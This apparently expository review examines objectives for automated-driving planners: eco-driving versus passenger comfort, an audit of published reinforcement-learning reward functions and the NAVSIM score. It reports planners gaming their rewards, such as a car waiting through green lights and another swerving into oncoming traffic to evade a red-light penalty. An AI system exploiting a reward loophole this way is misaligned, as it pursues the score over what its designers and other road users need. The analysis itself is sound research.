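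The real saving would be smaller. The model assumes an idling engine burns no fuel, which is true only if the car switches the engine off. And because air resistance grows with the square of speed, a car that keeps speeding up and slowing down loses more energy to the air than one that covers the same distance in the same time at a steady speed.

### How the weight on jerk changes the driving

Whitehair and colleagues wanted to know when pulse-and-glide remains the best choice once comfort counts too. Their planner minimises

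J = average over time of (fuel rate − C·v + ½R·u²)

Here v is speed and C is the reward for it, without which the optimal plan would be to stay parked. The last term penalizes discomfort, where u is the rate at which the driving force changes, roughly the car's mass times its jerk, and R is the penalty's weight.

When R is zero, the best plan switches between power and coasting infinitely fast. Shorter cycles keep the speed closer to constant and so reduce the extra drag, and nothing in the formula penalizes the jolts. No real engine could do this, but a planner with that objective would switch as fast as the hardware allowed. Each speed has a critical value of R, below which pulse-and-glide is best and above which it is best to hold a steady speed.

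Whitehair and colleagues also found that above 33.8 m/s, about 122 km/h, steady driving is best whatever the value of R. The van needs about 20 kW at that speed. Up to 20 kW, each extra kilowatt takes less fuel than the one before, so alternating between high and low power can save fuel, but beyond that each extra kilowatt takes more. The 33.8 m/s limit is less firm than it looks, because the analysis covers only small variations around a steady speed. On the same fuel curve, full 30 kW pulses with coasting in between would still use about 8 per cent less fuel than a steady 20 kW, before counting the extra drag from varying the speed.

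They then simulated driving at a nominal 15 m/s. Steady driving gave a J of −0.2324, a simple wave in the driving force gave −0.2810 and a more elaborate wave gave −0.3684. Lower is better, so both waves beat steady driving. It would be wrong, however, to read the last figure as a fuel saving of 59 per cent, because J also includes the reward for speed and the penalty on jerk. According to the published parameters, the van with the simple wave averages about 16.5 m/s, so it is also going faster. That extra speed alone improves J by about 0.06, more than the whole gain of 0.05. (This takes C as 0.04. The paper prints 0.42, which does not reproduce its own figure for steady driving.)

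The simple wave would also look odd on a real road. Its jerk is about 0.005 m/s³, far too little for a passenger to feel, but the van's speed drifts from roughly 43 to 76 km/h and back every three minutes. The jerk penalty removes the jolts, but the objective has no term for the drivers behind, who would prefer the van to hold a steady speed.

The weight on jerk thus determines whether the van pulses or cruises. A designer cannot derive that weight from the engine or the laws of motion, because it depends on how much the passengers mind the jerk.

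### What passengers feel

Jerk is the usual proxy for discomfort, but the evidence for it is mixed. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, put 23 people in a car simulator on a moving platform and gave each person 136 short pushes forwards, backwards or sideways. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s², and peak jerk went up to 15 m/s³. With their eyes closed, participants scored each push against a reference push. They later said which scores matched labels such as "excellent", "so-so" and "terrible".

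Acceleration affected comfort most. A typical participant found a forward push excellent up to 0.28 m/s², so-so up to 1.23 m/s² and terrible above 2.12 m/s². Sideways pushes were less comfortable, with limits 0.25 m/s² lower. Jerk had only a small effect, and on average higher jerk unexpectedly reduced discomfort. Twelve people found pushes with higher jerk less uncomfortable, and six found them more uncomfortable.

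This is probably because, for the same peak acceleration, a push with higher jerk ends sooner. Some participants said the sharpest pushes were too brief to matter, while others disliked the kick. De Winkel and colleagues therefore did not rule out that strong jerk worsens discomfort, and thought that duration might also need to be considered. Participants also felt only single pushes, whereas pulse-and-glide repeats them.

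In *Investigating comfort-oriented optimization of eco-driving cruising strategy*, Xue, Ballo and colleagues (2025) put eight people in a moving simulator while an electric car repeatedly sped up and coasted on an empty motorway. They varied the jerk by changing how quickly the accelerator opened and closed. On average, riders said they noticed the jerk at about 0.4 m/s³, found it annoying at about 0.8 m/s³ and found it unacceptable at about 2.1 m/s³. These thresholds hardly differed between 50, 80 and 130 km/h, but varied more between individuals. At 50 km/h, one person noticed a jerk of 0.2 m/s³, while another noticed it only at 0.65 m/s³.

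The two experiments are compatible, since someone may tolerate one sharp push and still be annoyed by the twentieth. But they suggest that a single cap on jerk is a crude measure of comfort.

Many of the jerk limits in use have a weak basis. International standards for adaptive cruise control limit negative jerk to between 2.5 and 5 m/s³, depending on speed, but de Winkel and colleagues note that the standard they examined gives no empirical grounds for its values. Researchers still cite a 1976 survey of public transport in which Hoberock considered jerk above 2.94 m/s³ unlikely to be acceptable. Other studies listed by Xue and colleagues put the limit at 0.9 m/s³ or lower, partly because standing bus passengers lose their balance at about 0.6 m/s³. When a planner discards every trajectory above a jerk limit, as Wang's does, which ones it discards depends on which of these figures its designer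 chose.

Motion sickness is a separate problem, and limits on jerk do little to prevent it. According to *Moving in a Moving World*, a review of motion sickness research, slow oscillation at 0.1 to 0.5 cycles per second causes nausea, most strongly near 0.16. The review also cites work in which fore-and-aft movement made people sicker than up-and-down movement of similar strength. A car whose acceleration swings by 0.5 m/s² either way at 0.16 cycles per second has a peak jerk of only 0.5 m/s³. That is below the level that Xue's riders found annoying, but the oscillation is at the frequency most associated with sickness.

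The frequency at which motion sickness peaks may differ between people. Irmak, de Winkel and colleagues (2021), in *Individual motion perception parameters and motion sickness frequency sensitivity in fore-aft motion*, moved 23 blindfolded people back and forth for up to half an hour per session, at five frequencies from 0.15 to 0.5 cycles per second. Seven reached mild nausea in at least one session. The group as a whole showed no clear peak. Some people seemed to suffer most at the low end of the range, some in the middle and some at the top, although the evidence for these individual patterns depended on the statistical criterion.

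Xue and colleagues tested cycles lasting about 9 to 16 seconds, or 0.06 to 0.11 cycles per second, which puts most of them just below the frequency range that causes sickness. They did not measure sickness. The riders tried each pattern once and then said whether they would choose it for a long journey, which is hard to judge before nausea has had time to build up. Whether these patterns cause sickness matters more for automated cars because, as *Changes in Electroencephalography Activity of Sensory Areas Linked to Car Sickness* notes, passengers are the most likely to get car-sick and automation turns drivers into passengers.

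### How much fuel comfort costs

The best evidence for petrol cars comes from *A Driveability Study on Automated Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (2020), in which people rated pulse-and-glide on test drives. The study concluded that drivers would not accept the most economical version because of its high acceleration and sudden transitions, but that only sceptical customers would notice the pattern if acceleration, jerk and the length of the glide were limited. In simulations, this gentler version still cut fuel use by more than 18 per cent at speeds below 48 km/h, and by less at higher speeds.

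Sohn, Andert and Jolovic (2020), in *An Analysis of the Tradeoff between Fuel Consumption and Ride Comfort*, used the ratings to add a middle setting that every customer would notice but none would find disturbing. They simulated a family-sized car with two different petrol engines. Below 40 km/h, the middle setting used more than 30 per cent less fuel than driving at constant speed. It saved around ten per cent more than the gentle setting, and only a few per cent less than pulse-and-glide with no comfort limits.

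The car can therefore avoid most of the discomfort by giving up only the last few per cent of the fuel saving. A designer who looked only at the fuel-optimal version might miss this and conclude that passengers have to choose between economy and comfort. Making the speed pattern almost imperceptible gives up considerably more of the saving. The choice between the two gentler settings is harder, because somebody has to decide whether passengers should put up with a motion they can feel, but don't mind much, to save more fuel.

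These savings are simulated, and the comfort limits come from test drives in which people knew they were judging a car. An owner may feel differently about a noticeable surge after a month of commuting.

### Electric and hybrid cars

The argument for pulse-and-glide depends on an engine that is inefficient at low power. Electric motors are efficient over a much wider range, so there is less to gain. Xue and colleagues modelled a Chevrolet Bolt and searched for patterns with the best combinations of energy use and peak jerk. The largest saving they found was about 5 per cent, at 50 km/h. They then picked three patterns at each speed for a panel of 12 people to try:

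| Average speed | Low jerk | Medium jerk | High jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 4.08% saved at 0.47 m/s³ | 4.52% at 0.87 m/s³ | 4.71% at 1.19 m/s³ |
| 80 km/h | 3.27% saved at 0.55 m/s³ | 3.61% at 0.87 m/s³ | 3.79% at 1.14 m/s³ |
| 130 km/h | 3.02% saved at 0.47 m/s³ | 3.26% at 0.82 m/s³ | 3.55% at 1.23 m/s³ |

Most of the panel found the low-jerk patterns comfortable, or comfortable overall, for a long trip. Most also accepted the medium-jerk patterns, but panelists called them rather annoying in a sizeable minority of answers. A few people found the high-jerk patterns uncomfortable.

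At 50 km/h, going from low to medium jerk saves another 0.44 per cent of the energy. That is about 0.05 kWh per 100 km, roughly enough to boil half a litre of water. Few passengers would be likely to accept an annoying ride for that saving, but a planner with no comfort term would choose the medium-jerk pattern. Even the low-jerk pattern saves only about 0.44 kWh per 100 km, and some owners would surely give up that saving for a steady speed.

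Tian, Liu and Shi (2022), in *A Pulse-and-Glide-driven Adaptive Cruise Control System for Electric Vehicle*, reported a far larger saving of 28.3 per cent at an average speed of 30 km/h. Their simulated car took about 5 seconds to accelerate from 25 to 35 km/h and about 50 seconds to slow down again. They put an electric motor and battery into a software model of a petrol car, and they warn that their results may not apply to other vehicles. Xue and colleagues checked their model against published figures for the Bolt and came within 1.2 per cent of its official energy consumption, so their smaller saving seems a better guide to a modern electric car.

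Tian and colleagues also tested regenerative braking, in which the motor slows the car and recharges the battery. When the car slowed this way at 0.5 m/s², it used more than twice as much energy as at constant speed. Both the motor and the battery lose energy in each conversion, so letting the car roll uses less energy.

A hybrid powertrain can avoid much of the conflict between saving fuel and comfort, and it does more for comfort than any adjustment of the planner's weights could. *A Development of Fuel Saving Driving Technique for Parallel HEV* describes an electrical version of pulse-and-glide, in which the car holds a constant speed while the battery absorbs or supplies the difference between the engine's power and the power the car needs. The engine can still work in bursts, but the passengers feel no change in speed. Some energy is lost in charging and discharging the battery.

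### The approach to a junction

Eco-driving in town is mostly about slowing down and speeding up again. Hadjigeorgiou and Timotheou (2025), in *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization*, simulated a car that must reach a junction 100 m ahead at a set time and speed so that it can cross without stopping. Many planners for this task minimise squared acceleration as a stand-in for fuel. This measure makes a short, firm acceleration look far more wasteful than it is. Gaining 2 m/s in one second scores 4 and gaining it over ten seconds scores 0.4, although the extra speed takes the same energy in both cases.

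Their method, ECO+, adds up only the effort used to drive the car forward and counts coasting and braking as zero. It used less energy than the other standard objectives they tested, in both a petrol and an electric model. In one example, the car started at 8 m/s and had 18 seconds to reach the junction at the same speed. It braked for half a second as hard as the limits allowed, coasted for 16 seconds, and then accelerated as hard as it could.

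A passenger would probably find this speed pattern strange. Squared acceleration is a poor measure of fuel use, but penalizing it discourages this pattern, so replacing it with a better measure of energy also removes some unintended protection for the passenger. Hadjigeorgiou and Timotheou restore protection with hard constraints of 1.25 m/s² on acceleration and 1 m/s³ on jerk, citing an experiment by de Winkel and colleagues. The acceleration limit is close to the "so-so" threshold in that experiment, but the jerk limit has less support there, since higher jerk was on average slightly less uncomfortable.

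ECO+ kept the same overall pattern under these limits, but braked and accelerated more gently. Its advantage over a rival planner that approximates energy use with a quadratic formula shrank from 40.4 to 26.1 per cent for the petrol car, and from 10.9 to 4 per cent for the electric one, because the planners had fewer ways to differ when they couldn't brake and accelerate as hard. No passengers took part, so we don't know whether they would like the gentler version.

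### The drivers behind

The riders and test drivers in these studies judged only their own comfort. Xue's motorway had no other traffic, and Tian and colleagues limited pulse-and-glide to roads where any car ahead is far away. They warned that the driver behind would have to brake and accelerate more often or leave a larger gap, which would make the road less efficient and less safe.

If the driver behind a car using their pattern kept to a steady 30 km/h, the gap would grow and shrink by about 19 m in every cycle. Tian and colleagues set their own car to follow at a distance of 14.5 m at that speed. A driver who followed that closely would have to copy the pulses or overtake. With the slow wave in Whitehair's simulation, the gap would vary by more than 250 m.

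None of these studies measured what following drivers do or how annoyed they get. An objective based only on fuel and passenger comfort leaves those drivers out, even though their extra braking may waste some of the fuel the first car saves.

### When gentle driving also saves energy

On many other parts of a trip, the same driving saves fuel and suits passengers. Mata-Carballeira, del Campo and Asua (2021), in *An eco-driving approach for ride comfort improvement*, list the usual rules of eco-driving: avoiding needless acceleration and braking, using the car's momentum, holding a steady speed at low engine revs and changing up early. Most passengers would ask for much the same. The paper treats pulse-and-glide as a special case in which comfort and economy need careful balancing.

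Of the common ways to save fuel, avoiding braking saves the most. At 15 m/s, the van in Whitehair's model has about 180 kJ of kinetic energy. If it brakes to a halt at a red light, all of that becomes heat, and getting back to 15 m/s takes at least 12 g of fuel, as much as cruising for almost 500 m. A driver who sees the light early and lifts off the accelerator may arrive as it turns green, which saves most of that fuel and spares everyone a hard stop.

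Mata-Carballeira and colleagues used data from an instrumented car to sort drivers by the habits that made their driving uncomfortable or wasteful, and wrote advice for each group. They estimated that following the advice could improve their comfort measures by up to 57.7 per cent and cut greenhouse gas emissions by up to 47.1 per cent. These are best-case figures based partly on simulated fuel use. Hadjigeorgiou and Timotheou put the savings from eco-driving training, driver assistance and feedback at roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

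Xue and colleagues describe a simulator study by Chada and colleagues of an assistant for electric cars that uses information about the road ahead. The assistant reduced energy use and helped drivers keep to speed limits and avoid unnecessary stops at traffic lights.

Saving fuel conflicts with passenger comfort mainly when the road is clear and a combustion engine has little work to do, because a steady speed is then the most comfortable choice but doesn't use the least fuel. A planner that minimises fuel could therefore drive through town in a way passengers like, and start to surge only on an empty road. Tests in busy traffic would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

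## Nineteen published reward functions put to simple tests

A designer can find some flaws in an objective before training a planner by using the formula to score two imagined drives and checking that the better one scores higher. Knox and colleagues did this for published reward functions, and most of those they could test gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash than to staying parked.

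### The papers and the eight checks

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving. They included all 13 they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, and six from respected venues that focus on automated driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study. Only one of the ten gave its reward function, its discounting, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive. For the other nine, they had to write to the researchers for missing details.

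| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for how the car drives instead of what the drive achieves |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse gets the higher score |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores better than parking even at an unacceptable crash rate |
| Loopholes | The trained car repeats some bad behaviour because it earns reward |
| Missing attributes | Something people care about does not affect the score |
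| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the function until the trained car drove well |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem the car had to solve |

In the 2023 journal version, a failure on any of the first five checks is a flaw, and a failure on any of the last three is a warning. All ten functions lacked at least one attribute on the paper's list of what matters in a drive, and most covered little more than time, progress and collisions.

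The papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research systems, most of them tested in simulators. Their reward functions are therefore evidence of how researchers write objectives, but they reveal little about the software in cars on sale.

### Rewarding the method instead of the result

Reward shaping is extra reward for behaviour that the designer believes will help. Russell and Norvig's textbook advises against building such beliefs into a performance measure, which should describe the result people want. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers and arguable cases in two more. The functions rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping their distance, and penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, turning the steering wheel or, in one function, having the turn signal on.

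Most of this advice is sensible, but each piece is wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In one of the ten papers, researchers trained a car for a racing game, rewarding it for staying near the middle of the track. They reported that it did not find the best racing line, partly because it always tried to stay in the middle.

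There is a safe way to give such hints. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999, in work that Knox and colleagues recommend to designers. The designer gives every situation s a value Φ(s) for how promising it looks, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

(With discounting, the first term is multiplied by the discount factor.) Over a whole drive, these shaping rewards add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is zero at the end of every drive, however the drive ends, they add the same amount to every drive from a given starting point. They can speed up learning but cannot change which drive scores best. A car that goes round in circles gains nothing, and a car that has collected points for progress loses them all when it crashes. Eight of the ten papers used shaping, but none of them separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or argued that they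 were safe.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) describe a problem caused by unsafe hints. They retrained Roach, a well-known planner for the CARLA driving simulator, whose reward is similar to one of the ten that Knox and colleagues examined. Hand-written rules calculate an ideal speed at every moment, and the car gets more reward the closer it is to that speed. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Early in training, the car sometimes learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one, which earned a lot of reward with no risk of a collision. In many training runs the car later stopped doing this, but the finished planner still slowed down as it approached green lights.

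### Crash or park

To test the order of preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that stays parked. They assumed that all stakeholders would prefer the parked car to a certain crash. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten functions, but in the tenth a collision seemed to be impossible.

Each score is the sum of the rewards for one outcome, without discounting. The calculations assume no needless penalties before the crash, and a 1 km trip where a paper gave too little information to work out the length. The scores have different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

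| Driving task | Year | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Town driving | 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving | 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game | 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout | 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway driving | 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
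| Town driving, planned manoeuvres | 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town driving, learned speed and steering | 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

(For the crowd, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but their formula and their later results both fit −2,342.)

Only the functions in the top two rows give the parked car a higher score than the crash. The other seven give so much reward for ordinary driving that the collision penalty hardly matters. In the roundabout function, a car at the best speed gets 5 points every tenth of a second and the collision penalty is 10 points, so the car makes up the penalty in about a fifth of a second. The racing game had no separate collision penalty, which matters less in a game.

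The roundabout function also takes off 1 point for every second. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road for the last 40 seconds of a run. The car loses 40 points if it waits but only 10 if it drives into the obstacle, which ends the run, so crashing scores better. Abouelazm and colleagues use a similar example of a blocked road to show how penalties for delay can outweigh a penalty for crashing.

All nine functions score completing the trip highest, so a planner that can drive safely is still rewarded most for doing so. The test shows which behavior a function scores highest when safe driving is not possible, for example in thick fog, when many people would decide not to drive. It does not show that any of the trained cars crashed on purpose.

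### How many crashes driving is worth

A reward function can rank a guaranteed crash below staying parked and still favour driving at a terrible crash rate. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway earns 50 points minus a penalty C, and staying parked earns 0. If C is 20, the crash earns 30 points and ranks above parking. If C is above 50, the crash ranks below parking, as it should.

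Now suppose the car completes a share p of its trips and crashes halfway on the rest. Driving and parking have the same average score when

0 = 100p + (50 − C)(1 − p)

Knox and colleagues call this value of p the indifference point. Rearranging gives the number of completed trips for each crash:

p / (1 − p) = (C − 50) / 100

Each completed trip covers 10 km and each crash comes after 5 km, so the distance driven per crash is

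10 × (C − 50) / 100 + 5 = C / 10 km

The car earns 10 points per kilometre, so it needs C/10 km to make up for a crash penalty of C points. With C = 1,000, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 km. If driving should score higher only when crashes are more than a million kilometres apart, the designer has to set C at 10 million, as much as the car earns from 100,000 completed trips.

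The same calculation gives 0.11 km per crash for the junction function and 1.02 km for the crowd function. Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported crashes in the United States. As a very rough lower limit on what society accepts, they estimated the crash rate of a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. None of the nine functions set a stricter standard than that. Even under the strictest, the crowd function, driving would score better than not driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The teenager would therefore drive roughly 2,000 km per crash, and matching that standard in the made-up example would take a penalty of 20,000.

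The comparison is rough. Police reports leave out many minor bumps, while a simulator may count any contact, but the 2,000-fold gap is too large for minor bumps to explain. The crowd result also depends on how long the parked car keeps losing points. Knox and colleagues stopped counting after 120 seconds, the limit used in the simulation. With a limit of 60 seconds, the distance rises from 1.02 to about 3.2 km per crash. This function gives no reward for arriving, so with a limit of 30 seconds, parking would score better than even a completed trip, which no one would want either.

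### Why designers keep the penalty low

Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties small. A planner crashes often early in reinforcement learning. If it crashes every 200 m in the example above, it earns 2 points between crashes, so even a penalty of 20 makes parking the best behaviour it has found. It may then stop moving and never learn to drive, much as GT Sophy pulled over when Sony's team made its collision penalties very large. Driving scores better than parking at this stage only if the penalty is below 2, but requiring the finished planner to drive a million kilometres between crashes takes a penalty of 10 million.

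Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for a beginner depends on its skill, but the true objective should not. They suggest that designers write the objective with a risk tolerance suitable for real roads, then start training with a much smaller penalty and gradually raise it to the true value as the car improves. Designers could also start from a planner that already drives fairly well.

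This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues leave testing it to future work. It may be hard to do, because a planner that crashes once in a million kilometres would almost never receive the penalty in training and so would get very little information about how to avoid crashes.

In practice, designers choose the penalty and the other weights by watching the results. All eight of the research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions had used trial and error.

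Knox and colleagues suspect that this habit of trial and error explains why they found no disastrous loopholes, since a designer would notice a car driving in circles and change the formula. But the adjusted formula may work only with the learning algorithm, length of training and roads that the designer used. Using it to compare algorithms is also unfair, because the designer tuned it to suit one of them. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for temporary learning aids, and when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

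### Three attributes that resist definition

Knox and colleagues also tried to write part of a better reward function. They chose progress, obeying the law and passenger experience, and had difficulty with all three.

For progress, they considered the share of the route completed in each time step:

(remaining distance before − remaining distance after) / total distance

(The paper prints the first two terms in reverse order, which would make progress negative.) The shares add up to 1 over a full trip, so half a trip earns half the credit. This measure therefore gives the same overall score to the taxi that always stops halfway and the one that cancels half its trips.

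Credit for half a trip also makes a crash score better than parking. If the 10 km trip earned its 100 points only on arrival, a crash halfway would earn −C, which is below the score for parking however small the penalty. But the risk tolerance would hardly change, because the distance per crash would rise only from C/10 km to C/10 + 5 km.

Arrival alone is too crude a measure, though, because a passenger dropped 100 m from home has received most of what they wanted. Knox and colleagues suspect that the worst place to stop is usually far from both ends of the trip. How much stopping short matters also depends on the errand. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses far more than someone going for a snack, and the car is unlikely to have information about the errand. Passengers could perhaps tell the car when arriving is especially important.

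A designer could use legal penalties to set the numbers for the second attribute, but would have to convert fines and prison time into one unit. The penalties also leave out costs to other people, including the police. If the designer adds these costs, some of the same harm may already be in the collision term. Someone would also have to encode the traffic laws and penalties of every region where the car drives.

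The obvious way to measure passenger experience is a rating at the end of the ride, but passengers may tire of rating every trip, and their ratings may be biased. Knox and colleagues wonder whether it would be better to record whether passengers use the service again. But people also rebook because a service is cheap or the only one available, and a decision made a week later does little to show which moment of the ride was unpleasant. Knox and colleagues were sure that passenger experience belongs in the objective, but they did not know exactly what to measure.

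### Putting a price on everything

Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit. The score of a drive would then be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone it affects. Designers could estimate the value of outcomes such as comfort from what people would pay for them, and they would need no further weights.

The main advantage is that people could dispute the exchange rates. Few people have an opinion on whether a collision weight should be 10 or 100, but a regulator or a cyclists' group can argue about the price of an injury. The official value of a statistical life, $11.6 million, already provides a figure for a death.

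That figure is not a safety standard, and a regulator would still have to set a limit on the risk. Suppose a ride is worth $2 per kilometre to the passenger and the only other term is $11.6 million for each death. By the same calculation as before, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car kills less than one person per 5.8 million km. US drivers cover well over 100 million km per road death, so a car could be much deadlier than the average human-driven one and still score higher by driving than by parking. The official value is meant for weighing small changes in risk, such as whether a safer junction is worth its cost.

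Adding up gains and losses also hides who gains and who loses. A passenger's saved minute can offset a pedestrian's extra risk, even though the pedestrian gets nothing from the trip. If prices depend on what people are willing to pay, richer people's comfort counts for more unless the designer uses one price for everyone.

### Simpler rewards since the audit

Abouelazm and colleagues found much the same habits in 2024, but their review is not independent evidence, because it includes at least five of the ten functions that Knox and colleagues studied closely. Most of the papers in the review add the terms together without weighting them, and Abouelazm and colleagues object that this gives safety the same weight as progress. However, the size of each term acts as its weight. In the roundabout function, which is a plain sum, a collision loses 10 points and each tenth of a second at the best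 speed earns 5.

Some newer planners avoid many of these trade-offs with a simpler reward. Jaeger and colleagues trained theirs, CaRL, mainly on the percentage of the route completed. The reward at each step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route covered in that step, so a full route earns 100 points. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward while the car breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A major offence ends the drive, so the car earns no more points. T is a further penalty, equal to 1 for a collision or a red-light offence and 0 otherwise.

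This function fails the crash-or-park test. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. Covering 1 per cent of the route makes up for the penalty of 1, so on a 1 km training route, driving beats parking as long as the car travels more than 10 m between crashes. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small for the usual reason, so that early in training the car would not lose points for starting to drive.

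The larger deterrent is the loss of the remaining route, but discounting weakens it. In CaRL's training, a reward counts for 1 per cent less for each tenth of a second of delay. At the planner's average speed of 16.4 km/h, all future progress on a long 1 km route is worth about 4.6 points. With the extra penalty, a crash loses the car about 5.6 points, which it gains in roughly 12 seconds of driving.

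CaRL nevertheless drove much better than Roach in simulation. On a CARLA benchmark that multiplies route completion by a penalty factor for offences, CaRL scored 64 out of 100 and Roach scored 22. CaRL also collided with vehicles at about a seventh of Roach's rate. Much of the gain came from 30 times as much training and other improvements. When Jaeger and colleagues gave both rewards the same small amount of training, each with a batch size (the number of driving samples used for one update) that suited it, CaRL's simple reward led by only 38 to 34. But with the larger batches needed to train on much more data, the score with Roach's reward fell to 2. On many routes the car stayed where it was and collected reward for its good position and direction.

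A simple reward can also fail in the opposite way. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier reward by Lu and colleagues that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. It passes the crash-or-park test easily, but in traffic that reacts to the car, the car scores best by never moving. The car learned to drive only because it was also trained to imitate human drivers, and because the recorded traffic would hit it if it stood still.

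GIGAFLOW, a planner that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025, uses more terms but does not fix their weights in advance. It learned by self-play, with copies of the same network controlling the road users around it. Each copy received different weights as an input, so some drove cautiously and others received almost no penalty for collisions. The designers still have to choose weights when they deploy the planner. *SHRED* (2026) goes further and gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate reward functions.

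Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu and published their reward in full. A car earns 0.25 points for each of up to eight waypoints, which are about five seconds apart, so a full trip earns 2. A collision costs

C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is the speed in metres per second. C varies between 0 and 1 in training, and they set it to 1 for testing. At 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, a crash halfway then earns 1 − 2 = −1. A car standing still in the middle of its lane earns about 0. (Small rewards for moving and for keeping to the lane change these totals by about 0.1.) This function passes the crash-or-park test, but its risk tolerance is still very high. The car earns back the collision penalty over eight waypoints, so driving beats parking as long as it crashes less than once every 400 m.

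Yet GIGAFLOW, whose reward Sisask and colleagues followed, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. If its weights were similar, a high risk tolerance did not prevent a very low crash rate. The indifference point gives the worst driving that would still score above parking, and a skilled planner can drive far better than that. When it can avoid a crash with almost no loss of progress, even a small penalty is enough to make it do so.

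The crash penalty matters more when driving safely takes longer. With the weights that Sisask and colleagues used for testing, a 1 per cent chance of a crash at 10 m/s lowers the expected reward by at most 0.04 points, including the waypoints the car might lose. The car earns that much from 8 m of progress, so a planner maximising this reward should accept the risk to save one second. GIGAFLOW's long record also comes from driving among copies of itself. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that planners trained this way can diverge from human behaviour and may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

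Sisask and colleagues' planners scored about 30 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. They included no penalty for running a stop sign, partly because their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the car usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming.

The researchers had included a penalty for running red lights. They individually inspected 110 red-light violations by one planner and attributed most of them to a difference between the two simulators' rules. In about 16 per cent, the car had avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane. The simulator applied the penalty when a car crossed the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so the car could drive past the end of it. A calculation like the crash-or-park test would not have revealed this, because the flaw was in how the stop lines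 were drawn on the map.

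## A benchmark score used as a training target

The main benchmark for comparing planners that work directly from camera images is NAVSIM, which scores each plan with a published formula. Several teams now train their planners to maximise that score. They therefore use it as an objective, like the reward functions above, and also as evidence that the training worked.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

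Closed-loop evaluation is the more realistic way to test a planner in simulation. The car carries out the start of a plan, the simulator works out the new scene, and the planner plans again from there. This is slow and requires artificial camera images from places the real car never went. In open-loop evaluation, the planner makes one plan from a recorded scene and does not plan again from the resulting scene. The traditional open-loop measure was the plan's distance from the human driver's path, which penalises a safe plan just for differing from that path.

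*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise. The planner receives sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It returns a plan for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of a car along that plan, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The standard test set has about 12,000 scenes and excludes those a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction.

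Each four-second drive gets a PDM score. The name comes from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same formula to choose its own plans:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
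- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely manage.
- TTC is 0 if the time-to-collision ever falls below a threshold and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within fixed limits and 0 otherwise.

The first two terms act as gates. Suppose a plan passes both, makes 80 per cent of the possible progress and gets full marks for the rest. Its score is (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 11/12, or about 0.92. If the car leaves the road, the score is 0. If the plan instead breaks only a comfort limit, the score falls to 0.75, the same drop as losing another 40 percentage points of progress would cause.

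The recorded human drivers score 94.8 out of 100. Nearly all their shortfall comes from progress, because they cover only 87.5 per cent of the distance the rule-based planner covers when it has perfect knowledge of the scene. A planner can therefore outscore the humans by driving faster than they did. Dauner and colleagues note that the score also leaves out stop signs, traffic lights and fuel, and gives little weight to what happens behind the car.

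Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, fill some of these gaps with the extended PDM score, or EPDMS. It adds gates for driving in the correct direction and obeying traffic lights. The weighted average gains a term for lane keeping and has two comfort terms instead of one. History comfort checks the planned motion together with the motion just before it, and extended comfort checks that successive plans contain similar motion. Lane keeping and the two comfort terms each have a weight of 2, so the plan with 80 per cent progress now scores 15/16, or 0.94.

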